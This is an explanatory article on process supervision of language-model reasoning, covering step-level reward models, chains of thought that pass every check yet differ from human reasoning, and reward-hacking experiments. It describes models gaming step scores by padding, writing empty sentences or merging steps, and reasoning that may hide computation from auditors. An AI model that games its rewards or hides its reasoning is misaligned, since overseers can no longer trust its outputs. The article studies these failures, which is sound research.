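# Alien reasoning under process supervision: can reasoning pass every step check and still be unlike human reasoning?

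## What is process supervision, and what was it expected to do?

Process supervision is a way of training or selecting language models in which a judge marks each step of a model's written reasoning. In outcome supervision, the judge marks only the final result. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two methods on mathematics problems in 2022 and 2023. They hoped process supervision would reduce mistakes and produce reasoning that people could follow and approve of.

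The chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes while working towards an answer. The model generates this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot in general run a calculation whose length depends on the problem. A model that writes down partial results can continue for as many steps as the problem needs.

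In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned this way without worked solutions to copy. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a format that put the reasoning first. As training went on, its responses grew longer and its answers improved. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders what it has written. Rewarding the answer alone therefore changes the reasoning too, but imprecisely, because everything in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including useless or wrong steps.

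### One solution, marked both ways

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) includes a model's solution that shows the difference. The problem is to find how many masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model reached the correct answer, 12, through a nonsensical second step.

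| Line of the solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Three outings a day with two masks each: 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | no mark | correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 masks | no mark | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

Outcome supervision rewards the solution as a whole. For process supervision, the DeepMind annotators looked for the first major mistake, and every line from there on counted as incorrect, so a correct final answer after that mistake got no credit.

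People cannot mark every solution a model writes during training, so both methods often use a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the marks. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model predicts whether a judge would call a step correct.

Uesato and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They trained one by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and the other to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for the dataset, which they counted as the process-based method. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. But among problems with a right final answer, the answer-trained version had made at least one mistake in its reasoning in 19.8% of cases,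 compared with 11.4% for the imitating version.

Those last two figures are noisy. Annotators checked 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong, or rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. But the same kind of gap appeared when the team used outcome reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions (12.4% against 4.4%), so the difference is probably real.

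Surprisingly, the study's outcome reward models, which were trained on outcome labels and not step labels, agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps and with the outcome labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. That assumption fails on harder mathematics. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a finding from ProcessBench, a test of how well models find errors in reasoning, that the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

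### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and with far more labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained GPT-4 to put each step on its own line and had it write solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Human labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step met the same criteria and also made progress. Anything else was negative, and in nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at a solution's first negative step. If a solution is correct, the step labels therefore give no more information than marking its answer correct would, but if it is wrong, they also show where it went wrong.

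The labellers knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The solutions are far from a random sample, because the team mostly showed labellers ones that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current reward model. The team chose these because each had to contain an error that the reward model had missed. Only about 14% of the solutions in the unfiltered collection reach a correct answer.

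The process reward model reads a solution and assigns, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. The score of a solution with n steps is the product of these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, which is the reward model's estimate of the chance that no step is wrong. Neutral steps count as correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, and if one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08. Lightman and colleagues note that the product slightly penalises long solutions, but using the lowest step probability instead made little difference.

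In the main test, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In the conference version of the paper, Lightman and colleagues (2024) report that the chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the process reward model and 72.4% with the outcome reward model. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which a large process reward model replaced the human labellers and only the kind of label varied. Step labels again gave better results, at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie between the two methods in DeepMind's study to scale, and DeepMind had indeed collected fewer than 10,000 step labels for training.

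Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They kept that generator fixed and left reinforcement learning to later work. Process supervision trained only the reward model, which chose among solutions it had not influenced. The experiment therefore does not show how a chain of thought changes once step scores become the reward. Uesato and colleagues had used step scores as the reward, on easier problems. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 3.8% contained mistakes, about the same as when they trained against an outcome reward model (3.4%).

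One problem in the OpenAI appendix asks for a positive odd number t, smaller than 23, for which t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 23. Midway through its solution, the model replaces t + 2 with t − 21, which is legitimate because a difference of 23 does not affect the remainder. It then writes that the result looks simpler because it is now a difference of two multiples of t, though it is not simpler in any useful way. Lightman and colleagues call this justification strange and note that the reward model did not flag it but did flag the next step, which was false.

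### What OpenAI and Ought expected

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced these results, claimed more than the experiment could support. It presented process supervision as a gain for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because the method directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". It also said the reasoning would more likely be interpretable, since the model would learn to follow a "human-approved process". OpenAI described the result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that safer methods often reduce performance but this one had improved it. The experiment measured the performance gain, but the claims about alignment and interpretability were forecasts about models trained on step scores, and the experiment had trained no such models. OpenAI later chose not to supervise the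 chain of thought of its reasoning models.

Both teams cite an earlier essay, Ought's 2022 *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was a research organisation building an AI research assistant, and it wanted systems built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". The essay argues that people can trust a system because they have watched it succeed many times or because they understand why it should work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because the deployment plan and the modules it used were well understood. An AI system trusted in this second way could help with policy or with forecasts over decades, where outcome data are difficult or impossible to collect. It would also have no outcome measure to game, and Ought expected the danger of such gaming to grow as systems became more powerful.

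The argument depends on each component having a role that people understand. Ought wanted to limit uninterpretable computation and intermediate state, but it conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training shapes each layer to produce whatever values make the whole network work well. OpenAI's experiment graded individual steps without dividing the work among separate components. A single network wrote the entire solution, and the "steps" were lines of its text.

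The expectation that process supervision would reward human-approved reasoning weakened further as the method spread. Human labels are expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large body of work that replaces them with automatic ones, at the risk of a mismatch with how people prefer to reason. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so a step that no person would endorse counts as good if it tends to lead there. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels in training. Its reward model marks each step and then judges the answer, and it is rewarded only if that judgment is right. With 3,200 training solutions, it beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison at finding errors on ProcessBench.

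Some developers don't use process reward models. DeepSeek trained R1 without one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says one reason is that a model can learn to write steps that look correct to the reward model but aren't.

### Four properties in one expectation

OpenAI and Ought hoped that a chain of thought would be correct, readable, recognisable as the way a person might tackle the problem, and a true record of how the model reached its answer. The face-mask problem shows that a chain of thought can have some of these properties without the others.

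Reasoning is valid when each step follows from what came before; Nwadike and colleagues add that the steps must also be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Reasoning is legible when a competent reader can follow it, and valid reasoning can be illegible. Suppose a model writes "3v2:6q, 6q2:12" in its own shorthand. Given the key, both steps are correct, but a reader without the key can't follow them. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a milder case, in which a step adds 42 to 16 when nothing earlier has explained the 42. The number may be derivable, but the reader can't see where it came from. The PRM800K labellers partly guarded against both invalid and illegible steps, since a step had to be correct and its computations easy to verify.

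Reasoning can be legible without being human-like, that is, without using the concepts and moves a person would use on the same problem. A model could count the masks as (3 + 2)² − 3² − 2² = 25 − 9 − 4 = 12. A schoolchild can check the arithmetic, and the identity (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab guarantees that the result equals two days of three outings with two masks each, but nobody would count them that way. It is hard to say how OpenAI's labellers would have marked this solution. They had no reference path to compare it with, which favours the odd route, but a step also had to be reasonable, and under their full instructions only something a smart person might try could get the top mark. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extended step marking beyond mathematics, uses nearly the same criteria and accepts a step in the wrong direction as long as the approach is logical. Human-likeness therefore affected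 the marks through the labeller's judgement of what was reasonable at that point in the solution.

Human-like reasoning also doesn't have to be faithful, that is, to reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model might have memorised the mask problem and its answer from its training data. It could then write "six masks a day, so twelve in two days", as a careful pupil might, even though it would have answered 12 whatever the text had been. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing for this by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. (Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many researchers use "faithful" for text that is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.) A faithful chain of thought can also be invalid. If a model really does add 6 and 2 where it should multiply, and writes that down, the text accurately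 describes how it got 8.

No labeller can tell from the text alone whether the written steps are faithful to the model's reasoning. Ought's separate components would have helped, because people could inspect what passes from one to the next. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of the reasoning in a single network happens in the activations, the internal numbers the network computes for each token, and that the written steps do not necessarily represent it.

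## Why could reasoning pass every check and still be unlike ours?

A step check accepts a chain of thought if every step passes. Correct human reasoning makes up part of this acceptance set. In the rest, either no person would have put the steps together that way, or the model found its answer in some way that the steps don't describe. Every chain in the set earns the same reward for passing, so that reward doesn't steer training towards human reasoning.

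Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct, so a textbook solution and a bizarre one would both score about 0.95 if each had five steps at 0.99. Whether a step passes depends only on that step and the ones before it, so step-by-step marks can miss the plan, which includes why the writer chose this step over another and what it was meant to achieve. Whether reasoning is human-like depends partly on that plan.

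How much unfamiliar reasoning passes depends on the judge. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it accepts any valid argument, however odd. OpenAI's labellers also had to find a step reasonable, so they accepted a narrower range of reasoning, and a reward model trained on their labels probably learns some of their preferences. A developer could tighten the check until only familiar reasoning passed, but that would also reject good arguments that people haven't thought of.

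This shows only that reasoning could pass every check and still be unlike ours. Which kind of passing reasoning a model learns depends on where training starts and what else the developer rewards.

Shipilov (2023) described an early version of this worry, which he called "Alien CoT". He argued that language models probably learn relationships between tokens that people cannot perceive, and so might reach correct answers through sequences of tokens that look like nonsense. He expected this if AI companies optimised for accurate answers or for using fewer tokens, and he suggested trying to prompt existing models to reason this way, partly because people might learn something from it. But a labeller who has to verify every step would reject apparent nonsense, so his worry applies mainly to training on answers alone, and alien reasoning would have to look more ordinary to pass a step check.

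Reasoning could pass every check and still be unlike ours in two ways. The model might write an argument whose steps a reader can follow but whose plan the reader would never have thought of. Or the written steps might look like careful human work while the network reaches the answer by a separate computation. Reading more carefully helps in the first case, because the whole argument is written out, but not in the second.

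### An unfamiliar argument

A short mathematical example shows what an unfamiliar argument looks like. The binomial coefficient C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the coefficients for every k gives 2ⁿ. For n = 3, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8.

The usual human proof counts the subsets of a set of n things in two ways. C(n,k) is the number of subsets of size k, so the sum counts the subsets of every size. One can also build a subset by deciding whether to include each of the n things, and since each decision has two options, there are 2ⁿ subsets. Someone who has followed this proof knows why the identity is true.

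Wilf and Zeilberger (1990), in *Rational functions certify combinatorial identities*, introduced a method by which a computer can prove such identities quite differently. Petkovšek, Wilf and Zeilberger (1997), in *A=B*, apply it to this one. Their proof starts from two functions, with C(n,k) equal to zero whenever k is below 0 or above n:

F(n,k) = C(n,k) / 2ⁿ

G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

The reader then checks that, for all n and k,

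F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

At n = 2 and k = 1, the left side is 3/8 − 2/4 = −1/8. The right side is −2/8 − (−1/8), which is also −1/8. The other values of k for n = 2 work too:

| k | F(3,k) − F(2,k) | G(2,k+1) − G(2,k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 − 2/8 = −1/8 | −1/8 − 0 = −1/8 |
| 1 | 3/8 − 4/8 = −1/8 | −2/8 + 1/8 = −1/8 |
| 2 | 3/8 − 2/8 = 1/8 | −1/8 + 2/8 = 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 − 0 = 1/8 | 0 + 1/8 = 1/8 |

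In the right-hand column, each nonzero value of G appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the column adds up to 0. The middle column must then also add up to 0, so F(3,k) and F(2,k) have the same total over all k. The same cancellation works for every n, so the total of F(n,k) over all k is the same for every n. That total is 1 at n = 0, so the binomial coefficients divided by 2ⁿ always add up to 1, which is the identity.

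The general equation takes a few lines of algebra, which Petkovšek and colleagues say is very easy to check. But a reader can complete the check without learning where G came from. The line that introduces G is a definition, which cannot be false, so a validity check cannot reject it. A labeller asked whether the line was reasonable would find it hard to answer, because the line looks arbitrary when it appears and its use becomes clear only later. Petkovšek and colleagues say that at this point they suppress "the natural where-on-earth-did-that-come-from reaction" and continue verifying.

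The book does explain elsewhere how to find G. The computer takes the difference F(n+1,k) − F(n,k), treats n as a constant, and runs Gosper's algorithm, which looks for a function whose successive differences equal a given expression. If it finds one, that function is G. The finished proof leaves out this search and needs to include only the fraction k / (2(k − n − 1)), which the reader multiplies by F to get G.

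This G does have a human interpretation. F(n,k) is the probability of getting k heads in n tosses of a fair coin. After one more toss, half of the probability at k − 1 heads moves up to k. That half is C(n,k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is G with its sign reversed. The equation therefore describes probability arriving at k from k − 1 and leaving for k + 1, and the total stays at 1 because probability only moves between values of k. So an argument can look alien merely because nobody has supplied the explanation. A similar interpretation is harder to imagine for some of the longer proofs. Petkovšek and colleagues mention a proof of a determinant formula in which the certificate contains a polynomial with about 850 terms.

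The example is still fairly close to human reasoning, because people designed the method and mathematicians recognise the cancelling trick at once. A model trained against a proof checker might produce an equally unexplained G that didn't come from any published algorithm.

### What happens between the steps

A separate computation is harder to illustrate because, by definition, the text doesn't show it. The essay *o1 is a bad idea*, about OpenAI's first reasoning model, describes how one might arise. Training on answers may strengthen a pattern that is better reasoning when the words are read in their ordinary sense. It may also strengthen a phrase that happens to put the network in a useful state, whatever the phrase means to a reader.

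A comment on *o1 is a bad idea* adds that rewarding understandable text would make the chain of thought look readable but would not remove such patterns. They could still affect the model without readers noticing them. The commenter compares them to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that people overlook but that make a network misclassify them. A possible countermeasure is to paraphrase the reasoning and penalise the model if it depends on the original wording, but this works only if the paraphrases vary enough to break up the hidden patterns. The essay and the comment propose a mechanism but don't measure how often it operates.

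The amount of unobserved computation also depends on the size of a step. In OpenAI's experiment, each step was one line of a solution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a version of process-based supervision, taken from Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, in which hours of thinking can pass between steps.

His example is a system that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors used in some cars. The system thinks for a while, with no internet access or contact with people, and then prints a proposed step, such as listing the existing technical approaches and what their parts cost. It repeats this process for each step. A person audits some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training uses the verdict to adjust only the thinking the system has done since its previous step.

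This arrangement is meant to avoid rewarding a system for what its actions bring about in the world. If a system did better at its task by quietly acquiring money or influence, training on results would reinforce that behaviour, whereas an audit before the action would not. Byrnes agrees that the scheme deals with this problem, but he objects that each printed step comes from a process nobody has seen. The system could brainstorm for five hours and then propose sending an email. The auditor would judge the email, but the brainstorming "need not be legible or human-like". Byrnes distinguishes the plan to audit proposals and train on the verdicts from the hope that the printed steps describe everything important that is going on.

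Ought wanted to keep the unobserved part small. Byrnes thinks that limiting the computation within each step would make a system safer, but he doubts that such a system could do much. He expects the audits to reduce capability too, because a system trained on them won't propose a good action if the auditor can't understand the reasons for it. He mentions move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo whose merits human experts did not see at first. So in the scheme he describes, the audit discourages unfamiliar reasoning in the printed steps but doesn't constrain the thinking between them.

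Byrnes is discussing future systems that learn to plan using an internal model of the world, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. If a language model writes out its thinking, an auditor can read that too. The auditor then misses only the activations and anything the wording conveys to the model but not to the reader.

### Choosing two of three

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that the conflict between capability and readable reasoning is general. He thinks a developer using process supervision can achieve only two of three goals: superhuman capability, transcripts that faithfully record the model's thinking, and transcripts that people can read. A superhuman model with faithful transcripts will think in ways that people cannot fully understand. If the transcripts are both faithful and readable, they will record human concepts with human flaws,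 and the model will not be superhuman. If a superhuman model has readable transcripts, they will be simplified or misleading accounts of what it did.

Gwern's main example is the chess endgame table, a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. It contains too many positions for any short explanation to cover. A commentator can say that White needs to get the rook into play, but that is a loose summary, and anyone who wants the actual reason has to follow the calculation. Gwern makes a similar point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Researchers who looked inside it for standard chess concepts found that these captured only part of what it had learned. Gwern finds this unsurprising, because grandmasters with exactly the right concepts would not choose the wrong move so often.

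He therefore predicts that a model's reasoning will become more human-like as it improves towards human level, because people's methods are better than its own. Somewhere around human level, its reasoning should start to diverge from people's, because imitating them would now mean repeating their mistakes. He says DeepMind's Go programs followed this pattern in how often they chose the same move as human experts.

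The endgame table does not quite show that the three goals are incompatible. A program can build such a table by marking every checkmate and working backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent. Each step is easy to check and accurately records how the program got its result, so the table is superhuman, faithful, and readable one step at a time. But people don't have time to read it all, and they have no summary that could replace it. This is consistent with Gwern's claim, which is about the limits of what *short* transcripts can represent.

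How much performance is lost by requiring steps people can follow therefore depends on the task. Little is lost for the binomial proofs. Donald Knuth writes in his foreword to the book by Petkovšek and colleagues that their methods disposed of sums he had "wrestled with long and hard", yet many of the resulting proofs fit on a line or two, so an argument can be far harder to find than to follow. A model might also surpass people by working faster or making fewer slips, while every step remains ordinary. Much is lost when good performance comes from weighing a great many small considerations that no short statement captures, as in judging a chess position at a glance. A developer can't tell in advance from Gwern's argument which sort of task a new one will be.

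### Why the reasoning might stay ordinary

One reply to Gwern is to accept the trade-off and give up superhuman capability. A model of roughly human ability with faithful, readable reasoning could do a lot of useful work, including AI safety research. The approach works only if developers are willing to stop at that level or someone makes them.

Another reply starts from the fact that language models learn from human text before any of this training begins. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point. One of its experiments has a small acceptance set. A network is shown a handwritten digit and must name a digit of the same parity. Any even digit is correct for an even image, so many ways of answering are equally good. Reinforcement learning settled on one close to the network's original behaviour, while supervised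 training on labels from an arbitrary correct scheme moved the network further away.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training examples. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success. It kept more of its earlier skills than it did under supervised training, even without a penalty for changing.

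This is a good reason to doubt that training will end at an arbitrary point in the acceptance set. But the nearest successful solution can be human-like only if some human-like solution succeeds, and there may be none within reach on problems people can't solve. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also proves that rewarding verified answers sets no limit on how far the reasoning text can move from human language. The theorem concerns what the reward permits, while Shenfeld and colleagues describe where training tends to go.

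A further reply is that a model would gain little from a private code, because ordinary words already carry fine distinctions. According to the essay *the unintelligibility is ours*, people who need to solve a hard problem add some notation to the language they have, as the inventors of calculus did, rather than invent a new one. The essay also finds that abbreviations often save no tokens, even in a model that might seem to be inventing a code. DeepSeek's V3.2, which earned less reward for longer reasoning, drops verbs and abbreviates names as it goes on. But "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a passage that took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand took 89 with the words written out.

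The essay concludes that the model is imitating the hurried notes that people write. As evidence, it cites a Chinese phrase in which the model used a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. Someone typing Chinese by pronunciation could easily make that mistake, but it would serve no purpose in an efficient code invented by a model. The essay adds that good English prose is much denser than most chains of thought, so a model could compress its reasoning a lot and still be writing English.

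That argument is fairly convincing about compression. Commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours* object that language can also drift without becoming more efficient, because nothing keeps it stable, and they cite strange repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The author replies that such drift is unlikely but concedes that the essay hadn't argued against it. In any case, a model can reason in an unfamiliar way without a private code. For example, the computer's proof of the binomial identity uses notation that any mathematics student can read.

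## What do models learn when every step is scored?

Several teams have trained language models directly on step scores. When those scores were the main reward, the models often learned to score well without solving the problems. Some padded their solutions with trivial steps, and others wrote one harmless sentence and stopped. Researchers call this reward hacking and have found ways to limit it, usually by also checking the final answer. The hacked solutions look strange, but they are failures to reason rather than examples of alien reasoning, which has to reach correct results.

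### How a step score becomes a reward

Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to choose among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the step scores become the reward. The advantage, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the model being trained gets feedback throughout a long solution rather than only at the end.

An early step affects everything after it, so training usually credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. This rule comes from older uses of reinforcement learning, such as games, and it strongly affects what a model learns to write.

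Suppose a reward model gives the five steps of a decent solution 0.95, 0.97, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98. A second solution adds to these ten true but redundant steps, such as restating the question, which score 0.99 each. A third is one sentence announcing that the problem will now be solved, which also scores 0.99.

| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful steps | 4.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
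| Five useful steps and ten redundant ones | 14.66 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| One empty sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The redundant steps add 9.9 to the sum, so a model trained on the sum should learn to pad its solutions. They multiply the product by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so training on the product should favour shorter solutions. The minimum doesn't change. However, both the product and the minimum rank the empty sentence above the real solution, because every real step carries some risk of being wrong.

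The textbook's formula uses the logarithm of each probability as the reward. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the product, so each extra step also slightly lowers the total reward.

### Padding and empty answers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, adding step scores to the reward for right answers. The reward model that scored the steps had learned from automatic labels, in which a step counted as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

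Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH. Training on right answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and fell further in later passes.

One of the resulting solutions shows why. The problem asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model wrote "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), without giving a pattern or a formula. It continued with single words and an emoji. These late steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but because the scores were summed, each one still raised the total. The total reached 146.42, while a right answer was worth 5.

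Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.98 gets zero and a step scored 0.2 gets -0.7, so padding a solution with extra steps no longer raises its total reward. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. When training adds up these differences, the later scores cancel, leaving each step with its own score plus any reward for the answer, however many steps follow.

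With both corrections the model solved 31.4% of the problems, less than a point more than with right answers alone, so most of the benefit came from undoing the damage done by the uncorrected scores. The corrected scores also improved five larger or more specialised Qwen models on nearly every measure, though the best of them gained almost nothing when it wrote its single most likely solution.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of the step rewards with their minimum. They trained a reward model on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. When they used the sum instead, the mathematics models' training collapsed after 25 updates.

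They traced the collapse to attempts that began with a few sentences of planning, which scored well, followed by faulty working, which scored badly. Adding up the scores made planning more likely and working less likely, until the model planned and never solved anything. Under the minimum rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. This makes a wrong solution less likely as a whole, with the largest reduction at its first wrong step.

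This worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training and 48.3% when trained on right answers alone. On one benchmark, it matched the accuracy of training on right answers in about 30% of the updates. This is good evidence that step scores can teach a model something. But the averages come from the best version saved during each run, and every run that used only step scores eventually went wrong. This one did so after about 270 updates, when the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

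The reward model reads from left to right, so it scores a harmless first sentence without knowing whether a solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues think such hacking is unavoidable with this kind of reward model, but they prevented it by supplying correct answers for a tenth of the problems. This also raised average accuracy across five benchmarks to 53.3%, though nearly all of the increase came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose by less than a point. The correct answers clearly made training more stable, but their effect on ability is less certain.

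Another of their failures came from a way of calculating the reward that happened to penalise attempts with more steps. The model responded by writing its whole solution as a single step, so the reward model gave one mark for everything, which defeats the purpose of marking steps. Byrnes's worry about how much thinking fits between two checks therefore applies to language models too, if the model controls where a step ends.

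Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, removed the reward for right answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a hard American competition, using two public reward models in turn. With the one from the Qwen team, they used the lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 updates the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

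The other reward model, Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success, so the team used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out what the reward model was responding to, the team reworded solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on phrasing. The rest remained after rewording, but it probably didn't reflect better mathematics either, since accuracy on the training problems had barely changed.

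A model this small had little chance of solving AIME problems, and it received no reward for correct answers. The experiment shows which loopholes these reward models leave open, but it is weaker evidence of what a stronger model would do when it can find real solutions.

### How well the judges find mistakes

A model can exploit a reward model only where the reward model is wrong, so the error rate of step judges matters. *ProcessBench* (2024) measures it with 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. The judge has to find that step or report that the solution has no errors.

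On the benchmark's hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions with right answers had faulty reasoning. The share was lower on easier problems, at 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 32.2% on another olympiad-level collection.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared three ways of labelling the steps that a reward model learns from. The first uses continuations, as Gao and colleagues did, the second asks a large language model to judge each step, and the third uses the human labels of PRM800K. The scores below are the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero.

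| Source of the labels | Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave better results on all but the easiest problems, with less than a third of the data. But even the reward model trained on them found the first error in only 29.8% of the flawed solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, so a lot of wrong reasoning could still pass.

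Labels from continuations, like those of *Math-Shepherd*, are noisy because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a good one. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions for which these labels and a language model's labels agreed on where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest worked about as well as training on the full set with the language model's labels.

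They also found that many process reward models had shifted towards judging the outcome. In a large share of solutions, the step that states the final answer got the lowest score. If the lowest step score determines the total, such a model mostly estimates whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues connect this to the usual test of a reward model, which has it pick the best of several solutions and checks only the final answer of the one it picks. A reward model that overlooks faulty steps loses no points on that test if the answer is right. When they ran the test with eight solutions to choose from, the ranking reversed, and the reward model trained on continuations did slightly better than the one trained on human labels. Neither did as well as taking the most common answer.

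In 2026, human labels still seemed useful for finding errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several reward models on ProcessBench, and a Qwen model trained with large-scale step supervision did best overall. But step labels may not be essential, since the outcome-trained judge described earlier did very well without them.

These tests count missed errors and false alarms on solutions that language models wrote for competition problems. They don't separate out steps that are valid but unfamiliar, and a reward model's training could raise or lower its scores for them. A reward model that mostly predicts whether the final answer will be correct may accept an unusual step, while one trained on continuations may reject a sound but unusual step because the model writing the continuations can't use it.

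### Where the method stands now

*DeepSeek-R1* reports trying process reward models and giving them up for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the paper says that training with a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes resources and complicates the rest of training. The process reward models were still good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit did not justify the extra computation.

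Another paper, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025), supports the first two complaints. The team tried dividing reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags. They scored the pieces with a language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped on either of the two datasets, at any of the three model sizes. A plausible reward for linear algebra also differed substantially from one for logical inference.

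By 2026 the standard diagnosis was that summing the step scores is a main cause of reward hacking and that taking the minimum score instead reduces it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats this finding from Cheng and colleagues and adds that accurate step rewards require expertise and careful annotation. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can still produce overlong or unnecessary reasoning unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

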